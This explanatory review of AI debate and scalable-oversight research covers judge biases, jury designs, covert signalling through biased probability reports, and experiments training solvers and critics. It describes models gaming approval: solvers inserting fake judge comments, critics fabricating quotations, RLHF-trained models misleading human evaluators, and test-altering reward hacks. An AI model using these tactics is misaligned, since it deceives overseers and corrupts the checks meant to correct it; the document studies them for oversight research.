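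Replies added almost nothing here either. In the pairs that improved, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. A second consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems, because it supplied more advocacy but no independent check. One solution and one independent criticism may therefore be enough for grading, and they take less work to produce than a debate.

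In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could skip the judge and use the critic's verdict. The judge is there in case the critic can't be trusted, and this experiment hardly tested that. The critics were free to say what they thought, and they mostly erred by missing wrong solutions, rarely by inventing objections. A critic rewarded for winning might invent many more objections.

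### Searching for the disputed point together

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had the models cooperate instead of compete. Two strong models answer a difficult multiple-choice question independently, and the researchers keep only questions on which the models disagree and exactly one is right. In each round, both models look for the crux, the specific premise or step that explains why they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weak model then reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

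Jiang and colleagues report an average gain of 12.9 percentage points over standard debate, in which each model has to defend its first answer throughout. The averages below cover three sets of expert-level questions and two weak judges.

| Models | Judge alone | Two consultants who don't reply | Debate | Joint search | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
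| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Both pairs | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

The gain looks smaller against other baselines. The joint search beat two consultants who don't reply by only 5.1 points, and for GPT-4o and Claude it did worse than the consultants. On average, it did slightly worse than always taking the answer of the better model in each pair, although a supervisor might not know in advance which model is better.

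Debate's 49.2 per cent is no better than the 50 per cent a judge would expect from guessing, since one of the two answers was always right. The debaters had narrowed several options to two, which is enough to explain the rise from 19.6 per cent without any help from the arguments. On the hardest questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, debate scored between 33 and 44 per cent with every combination of models and judges, which is worse than guessing.

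The joint search avoids this problem by leaving the judge very little to do. The two models ended in agreement at least 96 per cent of the time, and when GPT-4o mini was the judge, it accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. It was hardly verifying those answers, so most of its errors came from the two models agreeing on the wrong one.

The joint search depends on the models being honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume. A dishonest model could argue the other out of the right answer, or two dishonest models could agree on a falsehood. Irving and colleagues made debate zero-sum in 2018 to prevent that kind of agreement. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, the joint search beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was about 3 points ahead for stronger judges, which could apparently get useful information from the disagreement.

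### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

Debate relies on honest debaters having an advantage. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models are also more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They repeated and reworded the questions, kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

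In both debate and consultancy, all four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had taken themselves. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The result doesn't show that truth has an advantage, because these questions have no agreed right answers. A model that believed something false might be just as persuasive about it. The result may also be due to the judge's opinions rather than the debaters. One question is whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. Most models will say no, and so will the judge, so the debater arguing against cheating has the easier task, whatever it believes. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same position about 85 per cent of the time on each question, regardless of which models were debating. This suggests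 that the judge's own opinions decided many of the debates.

Another model, GPT-5, compared arguments that the same debater had written for each side, without being told which side the debater believed. It usually rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant, and it found more evidence in them. A judge who rewards the better-looking argument could therefore reward a debater for arguing against its own belief.

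The 2018 proposal lets debaters pick their own answers, so the models' choice of side is also a concern. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described to the model a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then asked it to choose a side. The models often abandoned their own position for the one the judge would like, but they rarely did so when they were given no description of the judge.

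## Debates before judges with prior beliefs and biases

In the debates about moral dilemmas, the judge's own opinions seemed to decide many verdicts, but nobody could count those verdicts as mistakes because the questions had no agreed answers. Other researchers have asked people to judge debates about questions with known answers. In one experiment a debater used rhetorical tricks, and in others many of the judges believed something false before the debate.

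### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate four detective stories in which the clues fit several suspects but only one is guilty. In one story, Eddie, a high school's star quarterback, goes missing the day before a big game. His mother, who thinks football is too dangerous, has locked him in a room at home. One debater accuses the mother, and the other argues that Eddie staged his disappearance. In each story, the wrongly accused suspect was the innocent character whom readers of a mystery website had most often thought guilty.

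The judges hadn't read the story. Each debater set out facts that favoured its side, made its case, then replied to its opponent. Both could interpret the evidence but had to keep to the facts of the story. Liu and colleagues first generated a plain version of each debate, then had the model rewrite one side's argument and reply using one of four techniques. They applied each technique equally often to the side accusing the real culprit and to the other side, which separates the effect of the technique from the strength of the case. This produced 4 plain debates and 64 rewritten ones. The 369 participants each read one debate and named the culprit, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

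| Technique | What the side using it did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Rearranged where facts from its opening reappeared | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal wording that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Wrote more and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
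| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

With a shift of 8.6 points, a side that had an even chance in the plain debate would win about 59 per cent of the time if it used a technique, and about 41 per cent of the time if its opponent used one.

None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. Only about 80 people saw each one, so the intervals are wide, and the estimates are too close together to show that any technique works better than another. The result for length is also hard to interpret, because a judge isn't necessarily making a mistake by finding a case more convincing when it contains an extra reason.

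Liu and colleagues tested every rewritten debate on six AI models before showing it to people. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the side using the technique and none changed the other way, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on some model, and ordinary jargon or padding would probably do less. But a debater trying to win would select its arguments in much the same way. In Khan and colleagues' debates, for example, another model picked the best of 16 versions of a debater's argument.

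The opponent also had no chance to object to the rewritten argument. Its text was the same in the plain and rewritten debates, so it answered the plain version and did not point out any fallacies in the rewritten one. The experiment shows that these tricks can sway people who have heard a case for each side, but it did not test whether an opponent could prevent this by pointing them out.

### What the participants noticed

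After the verdict, participants were asked whether either side had seemed biased. Only 30 per cent correctly named the side that had used a technique, and 11 per cent identified the technique. Those who named that side correctly had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have made them less likely to choose that side, but people may also have been quicker to call a side biased if they had already rejected it.

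Participants identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent of the time when it spoke second. Each order covered half of the debates, so overall accuracy was only about 52 per cent. Liu and colleagues take the gap between the two orders as a sign that people favour whoever speaks first. However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two, and the second pair may simply have been harder.

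Accuracy was more closely related to what judges paid attention to. Those who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons, such as a suspect's motive. In the quarterback story, Eddie's mother claims she came home and found his packed lunch still there, but the lunch was in his locker at school. A judge who focuses on the lunch has good reason to doubt her, however well the other debater writes. Nobody has tested whether telling judges to look for such evidence would help, and careful judges may look for it anyway.

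### Judges who start out wrong

Debate looks better in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, which involved 507 people. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate but didn't rise after a consultancy. The researchers chose topics on which one false belief leads to others. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also think that a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a test flight.

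If the debate had only made people abandon their beliefs and guess, their accuracy would still have risen from 41.3 to 50 per cent. The remaining 7.6 points of the gain are therefore a better measure of how far the arguments led them to the right answer. People in the consultancy group started at 51.3 percent, so guessing would not have raised their accuracy, and they finished about 9 points behind the debate group. Answers that people gave with at least 85 per cent confidence after a debate were right more often than answers overall, at 75 per cent, but they made up little more than a quarter of all answers.

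In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected judges by their existing views about COVID-19, choosing 34 who accepted the scientific mainstream and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. GPT-4o, which had sources to cite, either debated factual claims about the disease before the judges or advised them on those claims. The judges could ask questions between rounds.

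| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. It beat consultancy by a wide margin among mainstream judges, but among sceptics the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Judges who started with the right answer still held it at the end only 49 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

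The two groups started with almost the same accuracy, so their general views about COVID-19 seem to have had little effect on how they judged these claims. Someone can believe that masks work and still be wrong about whether home-made cloth masks protect as well as surgical ones. Comparing judges by confidence is a better way to test how well firm beliefs resist a debate. Among judges who started out wrong, those less than 40 per cent confident switched to the right answer in 62 per cent of debates, but those more than 70 per cent confident switched in only 33 per cent.

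Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always claiming 50 per cent confidence.

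GPT-4o judged up to 78.5 per cent of debates correctly when Rahman and colleagues gave it the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

Carro and colleagues had more mixed results when they instructed AI judges to hold false beliefs. After a debate, accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions told each model to answer from an assigned point of view but to change its mind if given a good enough reason, so the results may show how models deal with conflicting instructions rather than how they revise beliefs. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and these models probably knew most of the relevant facts from their training.

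### Why debate can help while style still decides verdicts

Liu and colleagues compared verdicts on the same debate with and without a trick, while the other two experiments compared people's answers before and after a debate. The experiments measured different effects, so debate can improve people's answers even if style still strongly influences them.

Suppose 100 people judge a debate. One clue leads 40 of them to the right answer, and the other 60 go by general impression and split evenly, so 70 people are right. If one debater's style shifts the whole group's verdicts by 8.6 points, about 79 people will be right if that debater is honest and about 61 if dishonest. If only 55 would have been right without a debate, the debate helped in all three cases. Style matters more when fewer people recognise the decisive clue, as with Liu and colleagues' judges, who did little better than guessing.

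The debaters in the other experiments were also not told to use tricks. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify their debaters' methods. The most common was citing conflicting evidence, and emotional appeals were rare. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a trick worth 8.6 points could cancel a 7-point gain like the one in the COVID-19 debates.

If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out. An opponent could also point out the trick to the judge, which might work like the interface that highlighted manipulative passages in Smith and colleagues' experiment. But the judge would have to trust the warning, and a dishonest debater can accuse an honest one of using tricks.

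### Errors that a debater can aim for

As in the 100-step example, repeating a question corrects a judge's random mistakes but not its consistent ones, which a debater can target. If a judge always gets the same 2 per cent of questions wrong, a debater that can steer the debate to one of them will win every time, even though the judge answers 98 per cent of ordinary questions correctly. Researchers call this judge hacking, meaning reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors.

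Training can produce the same result without any debater planning it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers optimise AI systems for research, the remaining mistakes will mostly be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes of a kind that reviewers notice 90 per cent of the time, and 100 of a kind that they notice 10 per cent of the time. If training removes every mistake they notice, 10 of the first kind and 90 of the second will remain.

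The UK's AI Security Institute proposed a change to debate for this problem in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Bob can overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1 per cent. He fixes a rule in advance that picks out these questions, and if the debate reaches one, he supplies the answer himself. Suppose the judge always accepts that one thing caused another when the two rose together. Bob's rule can cover such questions, so Alice can no longer win by exploiting this error.

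A dishonest Bob can use this power to overrule answers that support an honest Alice, so she can win only with an argument that would survive the loss of any 1 per cent of the answers. As in prover–estimator debate, this favours conclusions with many independent supports. One reader of the proposal pointed out that the answers relevant to a hard question may be a tiny fraction of the answers to all possible questions. Bob could then overrule every answer Alice needs.

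The proposal also depends on which questions are used to measure the 1 per cent error rate. Researchers could use the questions that people normally answer, but trained debaters might ask such strange questions that most of them fall within the 1 per cent that people get wrong. Researchers could instead use the questions that come up in debates, but they would still have to assume that people get only 1 per cent of those wrong. In the discussion of the post, another reader asked how anyone could check this assumption for questions without known answers. One reply was that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes give better answers for comparison. Another was to increase Bob's share until it blocks useful work and then reduce it slightly, although the person who suggested this conceded that it "isn't amazing".

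### Juries

Developers could also use several judges. UK AISI has suggested this, as have Voudouris, Witte and Akata in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

The theory goes back to the mathematics of majority votes. If jurors make mistakes independently, a larger jury is more accurate when each juror is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time.

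| Chance that each juror is right | 3 jurors | 11 jurors | 101 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

When a trick fools most people, adding jurors makes the verdict worse. Diversity helps because a trick that fools one juror may not fool the next. Suppose three jurors each have an independent blind spot covering 2 per cent of questions. To win a majority for a false answer, a debater needs a question that falls in at least two of the blind spots, and only about 0.12 per cent of questions do. A debater who searches well may still find one. Voudouris and colleagues consider this worst case crucial, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, in which debaters defended fixed claims, measured only average accuracy.

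With human judges, Carro and colleagues got their best results from voting.

| Who decides | Accuracy before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| People who discuss with each other | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who discuss with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Most of the improvement in the first two rows came from the debate. The researchers formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had judged debates individually. Those people averaged about 61 per cent after reading a debate, so a majority vote added only about one point and a weighted vote about four. Discussion made no significant difference, whether people talked to each other or to AI models.

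When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 acted as judges and had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. The researchers had instructed some of the copies to hold a true belief about the subject and the others a false one, and most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three held the true belief. The models tended to give in to the majority. But in three-judge panels that did not have to agree, a judge who was alone in holding the true belief gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for a judge who was alone in holding the false one.

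Panels of different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, and lone or outnumbered judges were now more likely to give up a false belief than a true one. The researchers had also given these judges different ages, backgrounds and other personal details, so it's unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personal details helped. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, whichever method they used to decide.

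These results support the theory's emphasis on diversity. A jury of identical models is much like one judge answering the same question several times, so its systematic mistakes remain. Different models may also share blind spots, because developers often train them on similar data. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives this as a reason to expect AI systems' mistakes to be more alike than people's.

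### Honest verdicts with hidden aims

A judge or jury can also reach the right verdict and come away with a false belief about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance. She could prove her case by citing the bridge's design fault or the heavy lorries that have overloaded it for years. Instead she talks about rusty bolts, a blocked drain and an inspection that took place two months late. Everything she says is true, and the judge rightly rules for her, but he also wrongly concludes that neglected maintenance is to blame and dismisses the maintenance company.

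In the warehouse fire example, an opponent had a reason to bring up the 88 missing facts because they were relevant to the question in dispute. Here Bob gains nothing by mentioning the design fault, which would only further prove that the bridge is unsafe. He might not object even if he noticed what Alice was doing.

Holland and colleagues prove something narrower than this example suggests. In the 2023 protocol they analyse, Alice reports a probability at every step and Bob can stop her if he thinks it's wrong. They show that Alice can use these reports to reveal a hidden fact and still win. They measure how much the record of the debate reveals about that fact, and their proof doesn't require the judge to notice the fact or believe anything false.

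Suppose each step is the toss of a fair coin, so an honest Alice would report a 50 per cent chance of heads. Instead, she reports 51 per cent every time if the secret answer is yes and 49 per cent if it is no, and the protocol draws heads or tails according to her report. After 100 steps, someone who counts the heads can guess the secret correctly about 58 per cent of the time. After 10,000 steps, the expected count is 5,100 heads for yes and 4,900 for no, and the guess is correct about 98 per cent of the time. Each report is off by only one percentage point, so Bob has little reason to stop her.

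Under the protocol's own settings, a guaranteed safe nudge is at most about 0.04 of a percentage point, so Alice would need nearly six million steps to reach the same 98 per cent. But a debater who writes in ordinary language has far more freedom than one who can only make small changes to a number, because she can choose facts, wording and order.

As a remedy, Holland and colleagues also let Bob challenge Alice if her recent reports have drifted in one direction, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. Because honest errors tend to cancel out over many steps while a constant nudge accumulates, a window of 10,000 steps can reveal a nudge about 100 times smaller than a check of one step can. They prove that, with this rule, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while an Alice who keeps nudging by a detectable amount wins less than 1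 per cent of the time.

The judge has to do more work, because settling such a challenge means checking every step in the window. The rule also catches only a steady drift. If Alice raised her odd-numbered reports and lowered her even-numbered ones, the changes would average out to zero, but someone who knew the pattern could still read the secret. In the bridge debate, Bob would have nothing to measure the drift against, because nobody knows how many sentences about rust an honest argument should contain.

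## Training debaters against a weaker judge

Most of the debaters described so far were ordinary models that researchers had asked to argue a side, and they had not been trained to win. The 2018 proposal was to train debaters on the judge's verdicts, but this training can also reinforce tricks that win the judge's approval.

### Two ways to earn approval

Suppose a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly, and the judge accepts a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Its average reward is

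*r* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly (*p*), and the judge accepts 90 per cent of its correct answers (*a*) and 20 per cent of its wrong ones (*b*). Its average reward is 0.69. If the model learns a trick that raises *b* to 80 per cent, its reward rises to 0.87, although it answers no more questions correctly. To reach the same reward without the trick, it would have to answer about 96 per cent of questions correctly.

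The trick also weakens the model's incentive to be right. Each extra right answer adds *a* − *b* to its total reward, so the judge trains the model to be right only to the extent that *a* is larger than *b*. The trick cuts that difference from 0.7 to 0.1.

The damage may spread beyond the task. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a coding model that earns rewards by altering the tests it is supposed to pass. They worry that if this happens often enough, the model could come to act in general as though the ends justify the means.

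### Early evidence and an early remedy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that training for approval can make wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human approval. They then paid people to judge the models' work from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program.

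| Task | What training rewarded | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Predicted ratings from people who had judged similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

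Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, each question had only two answers, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the evaluators ended up doing worse than that. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and still made more mistakes, so the errors weren't due to laziness.

The text model learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The program written before training passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed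 the evaluator's first test.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward, rather than training in general, caused the model to mislead people.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried a remedy in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In each round, the verifier first learned from the true answers to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model then trained in two roles, earning rewards in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so. The next verifier learned from solutions written in both roles.

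Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. People given 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions, although nobody had trained the model on human judgments. OpenAI also trained a model only to get answers right. It solved more problems than the helpful model, but its solutions became largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful model's lower accuracy a legibility tax.

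Their method needs known correct answers throughout, both to train the verifier and to decide which role a solution fits. Developers without an answer key need another way to keep *a* well above *b*.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained debaters on stories that the judge couldn't see. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate training prevents reward hacking when the judge can see everything except the debaters' private reasoning.

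The experiment used competition mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The model being trained was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was frozen, so it did not learn during the experiment. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

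A single model played both the solver and the critic:

1. The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, then writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads everything and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward *r* is the share of those verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

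Kenton and colleagues knew the true answers but used them only to measure what was happening, except in one comparison version, where the reward came directly from those answers. In a second comparison version, the judge read the solution with no critique.

To track reward hacking, they measured how closely the judge's verdicts followed the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

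As before, *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number of right ones it rejects. *TN* is the number of wrong ones it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the example at the start of this section, the trick raises the model's reward from 0.69 to 0.87 but lowers the judge's coefficient from 0.69 to 0.14.

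### Without a critic, the solver impersonated the judge

When the judge worked alone, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The solver had learned to add comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or by an imaginary critic who had found no errors. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent.

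In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the one on top. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed, and the task is to find how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters afterwards. The right answer is 704, since letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The solver counted only 2⁷, or 128, possibilities because it recognized that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile but assumed that letter 9 always comes next.

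After its solution, the solver added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name, but this version had no critic. The judge accepted the answer. It described letter 9 as typed last, although the solver had put it first, and missed the conflict. Over the full training run, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Tricks like this may spread quickly because they work on nearly any problem, whereas a mathematical method helps with only a few. Kenton and colleagues suggest this explains a pattern in their results. A model that learned from true answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but a model that learned from the judge earned almost as much approval on new problems as on its training problems. If they're right, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could spoil the model's behaviour on all the others.

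### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this as recovering 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers:

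(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The 45 per cent figure is rough because it is one small difference divided by another. Given the paper's error margins, it could be anywhere from about 17 to 74 per cent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that these margins are too narrow, because several attempts at the same problem were counted as independent. The figure for true answers comes from a single training run.

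Accuracy stayed high, which is the more useful result. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to find each peak. A developer without those answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, and if the judge works alone, the rising reward will make training appear to be going well long after accuracy has begun to fall.

In one debate, the critic did what Irving and colleagues had hoped for in 2018. The problem involved three positive numbers whose product is 1. The solver showed that their sum must be at least about 3.62 and assumed that it could equal this limit. The critic objected that no three numbers reach it. The judge could check the objection with a short calculation. At the limit the three numbers would have to be equal, which makes each of them 1 and their sum 3, not 3.62. The judge correctly rejected the solution.

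The critic also attacked correct solutions. Its instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm solutions that had no important flaws. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did, because its reward depended only on the judge siding against the solver. A critic with more adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic because users will receive only the solver's first answer, as in the 2018 proposal. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. The aim is for only very solid solutions to survive the critic's attacks. This works only if the two sides compete, and models that are already misaligned might instead cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore want to start debate training before a model has such aims.

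Training also overrode instructions to mislead. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers that looked right, it at first made obvious errors and once wrote that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". It later went back to solving the problems and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a mild test because they only instructed the model to mislead. A model that had learned to mislead in earlier training might be harder to correct.

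### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic's word limit was essential. In early runs without one, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length, and accuracy then collapsed. In the notation above, a critic that always wins pushes both *a* and *b* towards zero. If the judge accepts 3 per cent of right answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones, the solver gains almost nothing by being right.

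Hackenburg and colleagues found that limits on length and pace made AI less persuasive to people too. But a word limit also excludes good critiques that need more words. A subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain to a judge weaker than both debaters. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

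Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and, according to Kenton and colleagues, insisted that the solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The critic has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack.

The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The judge could have checked each quotation against the solution it was given, but it often believed the critic anyway.

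When the solver could write a rebuttal, the weakened judge's verdicts tracked the truth better, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals were disappointing, though, because the solver also began writing in capital letters and making accusations. Allowing a rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, which needed less help.

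Two simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, and the solver learned to fool it even faster. In the other, the solver had to write short numbered steps, but its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format distracted the solver from the mathematics.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong and convincing the judge

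The critic stopped improving fairly early in the main experiment. To find out whether it could do better, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver's model fixed and trained critics using the true answers. They rewarded one critic for correctly judging whether each solution was right, and another when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its critique.

The critic that only had to judge for itself learned to judge well, while the one that had to convince the judge improved slowly. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and the second critic had a broader task than in a normal debate, since it had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones. Still, the first critic's success shows that the model could tell right answers from wrong ones, so ignorance can't fully explain the second critic's slow progress. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have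 been too erratic to learn from, or too hard to change.

Suppose a critic recognises 90 out of 100 wrong answers but can convince the judge that an answer is wrong in only 50 cases. The solver still earns a reward for the other 50, including 40 that the critic knew were wrong. Making the critic better at mathematics would do little about those 40. The developer would need either a judge that can follow the critic's explanations or a critic that explains errors clearly enough for the current judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reached a similar conclusion without any training, since debate helped there only when judges checked the critic's claims for themselves.

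The critic may also detect that an answer is wrong without locating the mistake, for example by solving the problem itself and getting a different result. Barnes was in this position with the two pipes. The experiment rewarded correct verdicts and didn't record whether the critic had found the faulty step, so its results don't show how often this happened.

A judge can also be convinced without following a sound explanation. In a separate experiment, the research group Arcadia Alignment published two critiques of a program that used a wrong formula. In the smallest interesting case of the problem, someone starts in the middle of a row of three points and steps left or right at random until they have visited both ends. The formula gives an average of six steps. The weaker critique also arrived at six but called the match accidental, and the judge still gave the program a 59 per cent chance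 of being right. The stronger critique gave the true average as four, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The true average is five steps. The first step always reaches an end, and the second returns to the middle. From there, each attempt has an even chance of reaching the other end, and a wrong turn adds two steps, so the rest takes three steps on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails, but its counterexample contained an error, and the judge accepted it completely. Training would have rewarded the critique for its false calculation as well as its correct verdict.

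### Why other experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a concurrent experiment that looks less encouraging. Another team trained a Qwen model on MATH, a well-known set of problems, with a much smaller Llama model as the judge. The solver became more accurate, and improved more with a critic than without one. But the judge became much worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, mostly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

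The solver was able to keep improving while the judge got worse because its training signal depends on the gap between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. A judge that accepts 30 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones makes a lot of mistakes, but being right still raises the solver's chance of a reward by 20 percentage points, the same as with a judge that accepts 90 per cent and 70 per cent. The signal could disappear if the critic's tricks kept improving until the judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often.

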